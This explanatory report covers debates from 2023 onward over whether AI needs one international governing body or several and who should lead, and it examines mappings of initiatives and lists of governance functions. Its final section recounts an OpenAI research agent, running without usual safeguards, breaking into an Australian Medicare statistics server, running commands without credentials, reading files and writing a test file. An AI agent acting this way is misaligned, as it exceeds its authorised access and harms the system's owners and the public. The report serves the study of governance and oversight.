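# One international body for AI or several, and who should lead: the institutional questions of 2023 and their answers so far

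## The two questions left open in 2023

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements through which states, often with companies and researchers, try to steer a technology that crosses their borders. Governments have debated the subject since at least 2016, according to *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024). The debate sped up after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies), China, the United Kingdom and the United Nations each launched an initiative. None settled how many bodies should govern AI across borders, or who should lead.

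Whether AI should have one international body or several is a separate question from who should lead. A few states can control a single body, as in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. Many bodies can also have the same leaders. In *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), Global Partners Digital mapped more than 50 active international AI initiatives and found that actors from the Global North, mainly Europeans and Americans, led most of the important ones. A government may therefore support a single body but reject every candidate to run it, or accept many bodies as long as its allies chair most of them.

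### What an arrangement can make a state do

In this report, "initiative" means any arrangement between states, or between states and others, that is intended to govern AI across borders. Initiatives range from a page of principles to organizations with their own staff, and they differ most in what they can require governments to do.

A declaration is the weakest instrument in law. The Department of Justice Canada defines it as a generally non-binding written text that sets out international principles. Conferences and international bodies commonly approve declarations, but states do not sign and ratify them, and their force is political or moral. A government that ignores one breaks no law, though its rivals and critics can cite the text against it. A voluntary code works in much the same way for companies and other organisations. It lists good conduct, and each organisation decides whether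 to endorse the list. A code does not oblige states to do anything, and no one has to obey any part of it until a legislature writes that part into domestic law.

The Canadian department defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "convention" or a "protocol" can be a treaty too. States can use one to oblige themselves to pass laws, report on their conduct or admit inspectors. According to the UN Geneva library's glossary, a convention binds only the states that have agreed to it. That limit matters a good deal for AI because a handful of countries host most of the development of advanced systems and chips. If those countries stayed out, an AI treaty would fail to achieve most of its purpose, even if every other country ratified it.

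A standing organisation has a secretariat (its permanent staff), a budget and a mandate (the tasks its founders have authorised). It outlasts the meeting that created it, and its staff can notice when a member fails to keep its commitments. The organisation's powers depend on its mandate. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) only assesses research and has no power over emissions. Organisations with strong mandates also take a long time to build. Kerry and colleagues say that setting up bodies like the IAEA takes decades, with treaties along the way.

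A summit is a meeting of leaders or ministers that creates no obligations by itself. Those present can approve a declaration, commission a report or open treaty talks. The host government still has real influence because it chooses the guests and sets the agenda.

When 2023 began, several arrangements on AI already existed or were in negotiation. The OECD, an organisation of 38 advanced economies, had its AI principles, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had 29 member countries and a network of experts. Member states of UNESCO, the UN cultural agency, had adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, was negotiating an AI treaty, the only one of these arrangements meant to be legally binding. Even the non-binding texts lacked full support. The United States, for example, rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 without adopting the recommendation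 (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

### From Hiroshima to the first calls for an agency

The G7 moved first. At their May summit in Hiroshima, its leaders instructed their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process", a working group that would cooperate with the OECD and GPAI and discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) by the end of the year. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, listed governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as possible topics. The leaders thus put the work under seven governments, with existing organisations in a supporting role, and did not create a new body with its own staff or mandate.

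On 22 May three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, asked for something much stronger in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" to control projects building AI systems far more capable than any that existed. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies would begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

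The founders proposed a single agency that would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be exempt from licences and audits. They said almost nothing about who should lead. They suggested that "major governments" might set up a joint project, but did not name any, and they did not discuss who would found the agency, pay for it or vote in it. They said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

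António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea three weeks later. At a press briefing on 12 June, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he told reporters that he would look favourably on an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked the IAEA because it was a solid institution with deep expertise and some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He said that only member states could create such an agency, not the UN Secretariat. A member state had announced an AI summit for later that year, and he said the UN would support it rather than compete with it. He could appoint advisers on his own authority, and he promised an expert advisory body on AI after the UN meetings in September.

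In that briefing, Guterres also distinguished two kinds of rules, which complicates his support for a single agency. He wanted states to make international law on some matters, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human control. For matters that change quickly, he thought fixed norms would soon be out of date, and he preferred that governments, companies and civil society continually revise codes and other non-binding norms. One organisation could do both kinds of work, but the participants and methods differ so much that two or more could do it equally well, and he did not choose between these options.

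The choice widened in July, when the United Kingdom convened what Guterres called the Security Council's first debate on AI. According to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, and the IPCC. Because these are an inspectorate, a standard-setter and a scientific panel, governments could endorse "a new UN entity" while meaning quite different things. Guterres left it to the advisory body to report on the options by the end of the year.

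### Four initiatives in one autumn

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, in a speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China sent the text to Guterres at the United Nations in a letter dated 23 October 2023. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's foreign ministry, is a list of principles and proposals. It claims equal rights to develop and use AI for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the announcement came a day after the latest American ban on advanced chips, so these objections were fairly clearly aimed at the United States.

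Only the closing sentence concerns institutions. In it, China supported discussions within the UN framework to establish "an international institution to govern AI", which refers to a single body. China committed only to discussions and specified no powers, founding members or timetable for the institution. It claimed no leading role for itself, but asked for a larger voice for developing countries and for decisions by consensus, a rule under which any large state could block what it disliked.

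Guterres launched his High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) on 26 October. According to the United Nations, it had 39 members from 33 countries, whom he had chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, and a term of twelve months. The members served in a personal capacity, so nothing they wrote could commit a government. In a mapping published five days later, Global Partners Digital classed the Advisory Body as the only initiative that explicitly sought a new UN body. That description matched the hopes Guterres had expressed publicly, but the members had not yet published anything.

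The G7's working group finished its main texts at about the same time. These were a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and G7 (2023) leaders welcomed them on 30 October. The code, one of the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, calls for developers to test for dangers such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models that copy themselves. It also calls for public reports on each significant new release and for protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

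But the code is "voluntary guidance", and each jurisdiction may apply it in its own way. The governments committed only to develop proposals for monitoring. A company that endorsed the code in November 2023 and then ignored it would have faced no inspection or fine. The leaders also asked ministers to complete a wider policy framework with the OECD and GPAI by the end of the year. The G7 ministers did so, again without creating an organisation. Seven governments and the EU took the lead, writing the texts and inviting the rest of the world to use them. Outsiders had little time to object. According to Global Partners Digital, the guiding principles appeared three working days after the last deadline for comments.

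Two days after the G7 statement, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended, including the United States and China, which is not a G7 member. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), they warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from "frontier" AI, their term for the most capable general-purpose models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies against them in their own countries, "collaborating as appropriate".

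The declaration founded no organisation. The governments instead resolved to act through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that occurs four times in a short text, and they listed future summits among those initiatives. The declaration did not rank the fora or set a rule for deciding which of them should take up a given problem. Readers could interpret it as supporting the UN, the OECD, the G7 or the summits themselves, which is probably one reason Washington and Beijing could both accept it.

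A smaller group met at Bletchley on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in a session on testing AI models as ten countries, the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. China is not on the list. The host had therefore gathered one group to agree on principles and another to work on testing models, so the answer to who should lead differed between the two days. The summit's more lasting results were modest in form. According to the government's statement to UK Parliament, they included a report on the state of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain had also launched an AI Safety Institute, a national body.

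By November, Altman and his colleagues, Guterres, and the Chinese government had all spoken of a single institution, but none had specified who would run it. The G7 and the United Kingdom, which were leading in practice, preferred to work through existing institutions.

### The interim report

The Advisory Body could, in principle, have broken the deadlock. In its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 21 December, its members concluded that the world needed a global governance framework for AI and described seven functions it should perform. Kerry and colleagues observe that they recommended no single model. The functions could be performed by "an institution or network of institutions". A reviewer for Tech Policy Press, in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, asked whether the UN should build new institutions or rely on its existing ones, and found that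 the members answered with principles and functions.

Readers disagreed about whether the report favored one institution or several. In *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the UN's press office said the report suggested tasks for "a potential institution", in the singular. The Carnegie Endowment thought the report presumed several, but conceded that the members had not settled how closely those institutions should be linked. The phrase "institution or network of institutions" does not favor either reading.

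More broadly, Carnegie argued in March 2024 that the search for a single institution had faded in less than a year. It cited the interim report, the Bletchley phrase about existing fora, and a remark by the White House's science adviser that different fora were taking up different aspects of the problem. This is decent evidence of what governments were doing, but weaker evidence that they had compared the alternatives and rejected one. Kerry and colleagues took a similar view on the number of bodies, arguing that existing efforts should run in parallel. They differed on leadership, proposing that the UN and its member states set out the shared vision. In March 2024, the Advisory Body still had about seven months of its term left and a final report to write.

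## What counts as an initiative and how many exist

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, includes an inventory of AI governance efforts in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). One page lists UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, a conference on AI and security, a UN hub for sustainable development, a forum between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a mainly Asian security grouping), and a declaration by countries of South East Europe and Türkiye on AI in the media. All of these are initiatives in the broad sense, but some have staff and a budget while others ended with a single meeting, so it is hard to say what a total count measures.

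The question of how many bodies AI needs therefore can't be answered without first choosing what to count, and that choice can move the total of existing initiatives from zero to several hundred. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the Advisory Body, describes hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles adopted by governments, companies and international organisations, and dozens of forums meeting on the subject. It also counts 117 technical standards related to AI by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. Within the UN system, it counts 27 instruments on particular fields that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding.

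The boundary is no clearer when counting organisations than when counting texts. *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Furendal and Lundgren, 2026) covers institutions, norms, networks and practices, formal or informal, and nobody could count every practice. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) separates existing frameworks that have added AI to their agendas from new ones that deal only with AI. A strict count would include only the new ones, leaving out UNESCO and the ITU. Some organisations also share staff. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the OECD's AI staff served as the secretariat of GPAI, so the two could count as one office or two initiatives, depending on the purpose of the count.

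Not every count is limited to bodies that exist. Natorski cites a mapping by Maas and Villalobos (2023) of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, which is good evidence of what scholars and officials wanted but not of how many institutions existed.

### Regime complexes

Political scientists call a field with many bodies and none in charge a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), defined the term as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They call the components elemental regimes, which are international institutions that each rest on an explicit agreement and have their own rules and ways of making decisions.

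Raustiala and Victor's example was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. For most of history people treated these as a common heritage that anyone could use. By the 1990s governments claimed wild plants as a sovereign resource, and increasingly granted patents and similar rights over what breeders and drug companies made from them. No single negotiation produced this change, which Raustiala and Victor traced through five elemental regimes: a 1961 convention on plant varieties, two accords under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres with large seed collections, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

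These regimes covered much of the same ground with different members, and no agreed ranking settled conflicts between them. A patent rule from the trade organisation does not automatically override a benefit-sharing rule from the biodiversity convention, or the other way round, so a government that belongs to both has to reconcile them itself. Raustiala and Victor expected that existing rules would limit what negotiators could write next, that states would look for the forum that suited them best, and that neighbouring regimes' rules would contradict each other in places. They expected diplomats to cope with the contradictions by choosing broad wording and leaving the details to whoever had to apply it. The Bletchley governments' promise to work through "existing international fora", without ranking them, is wording of this kind.

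The 2004 definition sets no minimum number of institutions. Orsini, Morin and Young proposed a stricter one in *Regime Complexes: A Buzz, a Boom, or a Boost for Global Governance?* (2013). Their definition requires at least three regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership, whose interactions the participants or observers recognise as potentially problematic. Declarations alone would not be enough, however many there were, because a declaration usually lacks the decision procedures that a regime needs.

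AI easily meets the looser definition. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the description already fitted, and in March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment forecast that a regime complex would emerge instead of a single institution. Under the stricter test, the Council of Europe's convention qualifies most easily as a regime, since it is a treaty with an organisation behind it. The OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation qualify only if non-binding rules count, and the Bletchley Declaration probably does not qualify at all. Several European states take part in the first three, so the memberships overlap. AI therefore probably passes the stricter test too, but because of a handful of arrangements, not the hundreds in the longest lists.

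A field can be a regime complex whether it has three regimes or a hundred, so qualifying as one does not show whether it has too many.

### More than a hundred institutions

*The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a conference paper by Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, describes a regime complex along four dimensions: scale (roughly, how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how far they overlap) and hierarchy (whether any of them ranks above the others). The paper applies them to a new dataset of international AI institutions between 2015 and 2024. Two fields with the same number of institutions could differ completely on the other three dimensions.

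Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg then published a fuller coding, *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, describes it as the first systematic analysis of its kind, covering more than a hundred institutions. Guey and colleagues report that it found the field to be non-hierarchical, concentrated in Europe, and only weakly differentiated by function.

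For someone worried that there are too many bodies, the weak differentiation between them matters more than the total of a hundred. Even a much smaller number might be too many if most of them do similar jobs, whereas a hundred institutions with separate jobs would duplicate little work. The concentration in Europe also matters, because a field can be crowded in one region and nearly empty elsewhere, which a world total doesn't show.

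The finding of no hierarchy is compatible with one body having more influence than others. Schmitt (2022), in *Mapping global AI governance*, had earlier sorted initiatives by the kind of actor driving them and by whether they worked inside or outside the existing architecture. He also found the field fragmented, but thought it gravitated around the OECD, which had considerable authority as a source of expertise and norms. The OECD has no legal power to overrule other bodies, but their members can still copy its principles, as G20 leaders did in 2019.

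It remains unclear whether a hundred is a large number, because AI touches weapons, trade, health and education, and each of those has many organisations of its own. Judging the total requires a comparison with other fields, such as the one Geith (2026) makes between AI and other transnational issues in *The AI governance regime complex*. Other researchers look at how instruments connect instead of counting bodies. A framework in Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* treats some instruments as anchors, which give others their context, and some as hooks, which build on the anchors. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, under which companies report on their practices, is an anchor for risk-management tools and a hook when it connects to the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act. On this approach, another instrument need not make the field less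 coherent, provided it connects to the rest.

### Fifteen instruments, scored

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, examine fifteen instruments and institutions in their June 2026 draft, a much smaller set than Geith's. Each had to be international, contain at least one explicit commitment on AI governance, and be among the most prominent of its type. They also wanted the sample to cover four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies such as the UN, regional strategies of the Global South, and initiatives led by China.

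They scored each case in three main ways:

- **Entry** records who may join. The paper defines four categories: bodies whose members must share certain values, bodies that select on capability, regional bodies, and bodies open to all states. The published table adds a fifth label, "club", for three cases.
- **Formalisation** runs from 0 to 5. A case earns a point for each of five things: a published charter, a permanent staff, money of its own, rules for taking votes, and clarity about who its members are.
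- **Orientation** summarises what the instrument emphasises. The authors gave 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of seven families of principles and then used five of them: orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The orientation score can range from −2 to +3 because three families add to it and two subtract from it. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the end of the scale closest to rights and safety. The scores below are the authors' own, arranged here by formalisation.

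| Instrument or institution | Entry | Formalisation | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | regional | 5 | −2.0 |
| Council of Europe convention | shared values | 4 | −1.5 |
| OECD AI Principles | capability | 4 | −1.0 |
| GPAI | shared values | 4 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | shared values | 3 | −1.5 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | shared values | 3 | −1.0 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | open to all | 3 | 0.0 |
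| UNESCO recommendation | open to all | 3 | +1.0 |
| Bletchley summit and declaration | club | 2 | −1.0 |
| Seoul summit and declaration | club | 2 | −0.5 |
| ASEAN guide (South East Asia) | regional | 2 | 0.0 |
| African Union strategy | regional | 2 | +1.5 |
| BRICS statement (large emerging economies) | club | 1 | +2.0 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | open to all | 1 | +1.5 |
| WAICO (as proposed) | open to all | 1 | +2.0 |

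The table's total of fifteen can't show whether the world has too many AI initiatives, because it is the size of a chosen sample. For someone worried about duplicated work, a more useful figure is the eight cases that score 3 or more on formalisation, since these have most of the machinery needed to hold regular meetings, spend money and issue rules that might clash. Only two of the eight, the UNESCO recommendation and the UN's Dialogue and Panel, are open to every state, and a government outside the Western groupings could reasonably say that two is not many. Four cases score 4 or more, and none of them is open to every state.

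The totals also change with small decisions about what counts as one initiative. The table puts the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in one row, though one is a meeting of governments and the other a group of experts. Separate rows with the same scores would give sixteen cases, nine with some machinery and three of those open to all. Merging the OECD principles with GPAI, because they have shared a secretariat, would reduce the original figures to fourteen, seven and two. The G7 process is also doubtful. It scores 3, and with one point less it would drop out of the eight, yet the G7 governments created no new body with its own staff for it. The table shows only the total, not the five separate points.

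Guey and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Their scores are structured judgments, and no one has yet formally tested whether independent coders would reach the same ones. They chose the two axes of their map, entry and orientation, from theory rather than from the data. The sample spans the main groups but does not represent the whole field. They also scored WAICO from a founding statement but several of its competitors from negotiated law, and early statements tend to be broader than mature legal texts.

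WAICO's row is already out of date. States signed its founding agreement in July 2026, a month after the draft, so its formalisation score of 1 reflects a time when it was still a proposal. If the new organisation earns two more points and stays open to all states, the count of eight will rise to nine and the count of two to three.

The paper's main finding is that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal entry with an emphasis on sovereignty and development, and it bases predictions about WAICO's membership on this. But UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and scores +1.0, on the same side of zero, so the finding holds only if the cutoff for that emphasis lies somewhere between +1.0 and +1.5. The paper places UNESCO near the centre because its recommendation ties development to human rights. Still, with fifteen hand-scored cases, a half-point difference on one instrument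 could change this result.

### Counting countries instead of bodies

In its final report, the Advisory Body counted how many initiatives each country belonged to. It considered seven initiatives from outside the UN that each spanned more than one region: the OECD's AI principles and the G20's (both 2019), the group drafting the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024), a GPAI ministerial declaration (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024). A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough.

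Seven countries were parties to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 193 UN member states, 118 (about 61%) were parties to none. Two countries were parties to six initiatives, five to five, seven to four, ten to three, 23 to two and 21 to only one.

Seven countries belong to every initiative in the sample, partly because the sample includes a G7 ministers' statement that only G7 members could join. All G7 members belong to all seven initiatives, so the two countries that belong to six must be outside the G7 and have missed only that statement. Without it, nine countries would belong to everything in the sample. The number that belong to none would still be 118, because every country that endorsed the G7 statement had also endorsed others.

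The UN sorts its members into five regional groups. The countries with no part in any of the seven initiatives included 48 of the 54 in the African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. None were in the group made up of Western Europe and some allied states. This fits the European concentration in Geith's coding. It also explains how one government can complain that there are too many meetings on AI while another complains that it has never been invited to one.

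However, the figure of 118 depends on what the Advisory Body left out. It excluded UN initiatives because it wanted to examine the others. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and including it in the sample would have reduced the 118 to zero. The resolution is not binding, but neither is the Bletchley Declaration. The count also omitted regional arrangements, which matter a good deal in the places where it shows the least participation. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), drawing on Cambridge research, reported that regional forums representing 62% of the world's economy had taken their own practical, flexible approach to AI.

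The Advisory Body's members thought selective membership was understandable while governments were still experimenting, but would become harder to defend as the rules matured. They expected their survey to be out of date within months, and on participation at least it now is. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. An African government that belonged to none of the seven initiatives in 2024 now has a seat there, and is also covered by the African Union's strategy and UNESCO's recommendation. Canada, which belongs to all seven, has a seat there too.

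## The jobs international bodies would have to do

The three models that Guterres named in July 2023, the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC, do different jobs. A governance function is a job, such as inspecting sites or setting standards, that an international arrangement does on behalf of its participants. In their literature review *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) distinguish functions from "models", their term for types of institution. One organisation can perform several functions, some of which other organisations may also perform. Geith and colleagues found that existing AI institutions are weakly differentiated, but this doesn't show which jobs nobody is doing. Identifying those jobs requires a full list of functions, which three groups of authors tried to write in 2023.

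### Three lists from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) identifies four problems that national governments would struggle to solve alone: spreading the benefits of AI, harmonising regulation between countries, making development and use safe, and managing the geopolitical competition that discourages states from regulating. From these it derives eight functions that would help. Four concern science and technology: safety research, expert consensus on opportunities and risks, the development of frontier systems, and access to those systems. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models.

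Ho and colleagues concluded that the functions needed vary a good deal from problem to problem. Harmonising regulation, in their scheme, needs only standards and help with implementing them. People usually associate monitoring compliance and controlling inputs with a strict international agency, but the scheme gives these functions a clear "yes" only for geopolitical competition and a "maybe" for safety. On this analysis, someone who worries mainly about unequal access or clashing rules has no reason to want an inspectorate.

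Ho and colleagues then grouped the eight functions into four possible institutions:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the IPCC, to build expert consensus;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, similar to ICAO, to set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, similar to the vaccine alliance Gavi, to buy or build advanced systems and widen access to them;
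- an AI Safety Project, similar to the European particle physics laboratory CERN, to do technical research on safety.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023) groups the functions into four roles, based on where the work overlaps and where existing organisations offer a precedent. It does not claim that this grouping is the best one, and it leaves open whether existing organisations could fill the roles.

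Maas and Villalobos started from proposals instead of problems. They collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions (Natorski gives 47) and sorted them into seven models by the main job each institution would do: building agreement among scientists, helping states agree on norms, coordinating national policies, enforcing limits or standards, preventing instability and handling emergencies, doing research jointly, or sharing AI's benefits. Their list shows what scholars and campaigners had thought of by 2023, which may differ from what the world needs. They found that proposals for enforcement were especially common, many of them for some kind of "IAEA for AI", while there were so few for emergency response that hardly anyone had criticised them.

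The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI started from unequal participation. Its members thought that AI's benefits were going mostly to a handful of states, companies and individuals, and that many communities in the Global South had been missing from discussions of how to govern it. Their interim report arranged seven functions in layers, roughly from those that need the least institutional authority to those that need the most:

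1. assess where AI is heading and what it implies;
2. make the various governance efforts compatible and ground them in international norms;
3. develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for managing risk;
4. help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit;
5. promote collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent;
6. monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses;
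7. hold states and others to account for complying with norms.

All three lists include scientific assessment, standards, compliance checks, wider access to AI and some form of joint research, although the Advisory Body treats joint research mainly as a way to share resources. Both the Advisory Body and Maas and Villalobos also list incident warning and emergency response, which are not among Ho and colleagues' eight functions.

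This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. Maas and Villalobos discuss Ho and colleagues' proposals under five of their seven models, and all three groups use CERN and Gavi as precedents. The lists show that specialists had settled on a common vocabulary, but a job with no famous precedent could easily be missing from all of them.

### Does form follow function?

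One could argue from these lists that the world needs several bodies, because the functions differ in who must take part and how much speed and secrecy they need, and no single body can suit them all.

The table sets six functions against these needs. The entries are rough judgments, based mostly on the trade-offs that Ho and colleagues discuss.

| Function | Who must take part | Speed | Secrecy |
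|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | experts from as many regions as possible | months to years | low, since the aim is to publish |
| Standards | states with leading developers first, the rest later | years by the usual route, too slow for urgent risks | low |
| Incident warning | developers, and every state whose systems they could affect | hours to days | high until someone fixes the flaw, then low |
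| Verification (checking that states or companies keep commitments) | states that host advanced development and large data centres | years to negotiate, then continuous | high |
| Capacity building | countries short of AI resources, plus donors and companies | years | low for training, higher for powerful models |
| Joint research | a smaller group with experts, computing power and models | years | high where researchers need a model's weights |

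The functions call for different memberships and different speeds. Ho and colleagues want broad geographic representation at the top of a scientific commission, because its membership affects whether governments regard it as impartial. For safety research they suggest a restricted membership, since anyone who works closely with an advanced model might copy its weights or learn how to reproduce it. They also report that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. That process would be too slow for issuing warnings about security flaws.

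But needs vary within functions too. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks at first, while lasting standards need wider membership. In safety research, people can test a model's behaviour through an ordinary online connection, but studying its inner workings requires the weights. Maas and Villalobos review a proposal for a scientific panel that would report every three years and also publish quick assessments on special topics. So even a body with one function would have to combine fast and slow work, or open and secret work. If it can do that, a central body may be able to as well.

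Large organisations already give different jobs to different organs, which weakens the claim that no single body can suit all these needs. The World Health Organization (WHO) has nearly every country as a member and an assembly that meets once a year, yet its director-general can declare an international health emergency within days. The IAEA has a smaller board that oversees its work between annual conferences of all members. Differences in speed are therefore a poor reason to found a separate organisation.

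Secrecy and membership are better reasons for having separate bodies. Ho and colleagues expect some states to fear that inspections will expose their secrets to adversaries, and they think security rules could address this only in part. They also suggest that a body sharing powerful AI may have to exclude states likely to use it for non-peaceful ends. A universal organisation could create a closed unit for such work, but the excluded members would be helping to fund a unit they could not join, and some would probably refuse. A separate body with limited membership avoids that dispute but makes it harder to bring the other states in later.

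The scientists' independence is another reason for separation. Ho and colleagues think a scientific commission needs a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers acting for their states. One organisation could write such a buffer into its rules, but the buffer would be more fragile if the same director and budget served both the scientists and the officials negotiating over their findings.

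The argument therefore supports only a modest version of the claim that the world needs several bodies. There is a decent case for separating work that requires closed membership from work that requires open membership, and perhaps for keeping scientific assessment independent of negotiation. That could mean two or three bodies. The argument doesn't require one body per function. Ho and colleagues instead put eight functions into four institutions, and Maas and Villalobos suggest hybrids, such as an "integrated regulator" that would coordinate policy and also verify compliance.

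### Functions that depend on one another

The main objection to dividing the work is that the functions depend on one another. Inspectors need a standard to inspect against. The people who write that standard need some agreement about which systems are dangerous, which has to come from shared science. Ho and colleagues themselves doubt that states will adopt an organisation's standards without a global consensus on the risks.

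Control over computing power links these functions even more closely. Developers of the most advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, and a few countries dominate the industry that supplies them. Ho and colleagues point out that this makes large projects easier to track and that governments could offer chips or access to AI in return for joining a safety regime. But hospitals, weather forecasters and ordinary businesses use the same chips. A body that rationed them to prevent dangerous projects would in effect also decide how much another body could do to build capacity.

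Separate organisations can manage if one needs only information from another. The IPCC assesses climate science, and its reports inform governments' negotiations in a different forum. AI could work in the same way, now that the UN has its Scientific Panel. Separation is riskier if one body depends on another's decisions, because one might promise a country access to computing power while the other withheld it.

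Sometimes an international body can set or check a standard while states penalise violations under their own laws, so a single body does not have to do everything. Ho and colleagues observe that governments close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification, and suggest similar import restrictions on AI. Another proposal, by Trager and others and included in Maas and Villalobos's review, would have an international organisation certify countries and its members impose trade barriers on those it had not certified.

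The objection is strongest for verification and the control of computing power. It is hard to see how one body could check for large secret projects while another, with different members, decided who received the chips. Ho and colleagues assigned both functions to the same organisation. For the other pairs, dependence is a reason to coordinate, but the bodies could do that without merging.

### A breach in Australia

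In September 2026 Australia learned that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into a government website three months earlier. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

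Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out a fairly exact timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it found a way to make the Medicare server run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

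OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

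Word of the breach took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent did, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. Each delay had a different cause, and an international body could not have shortened all of them.

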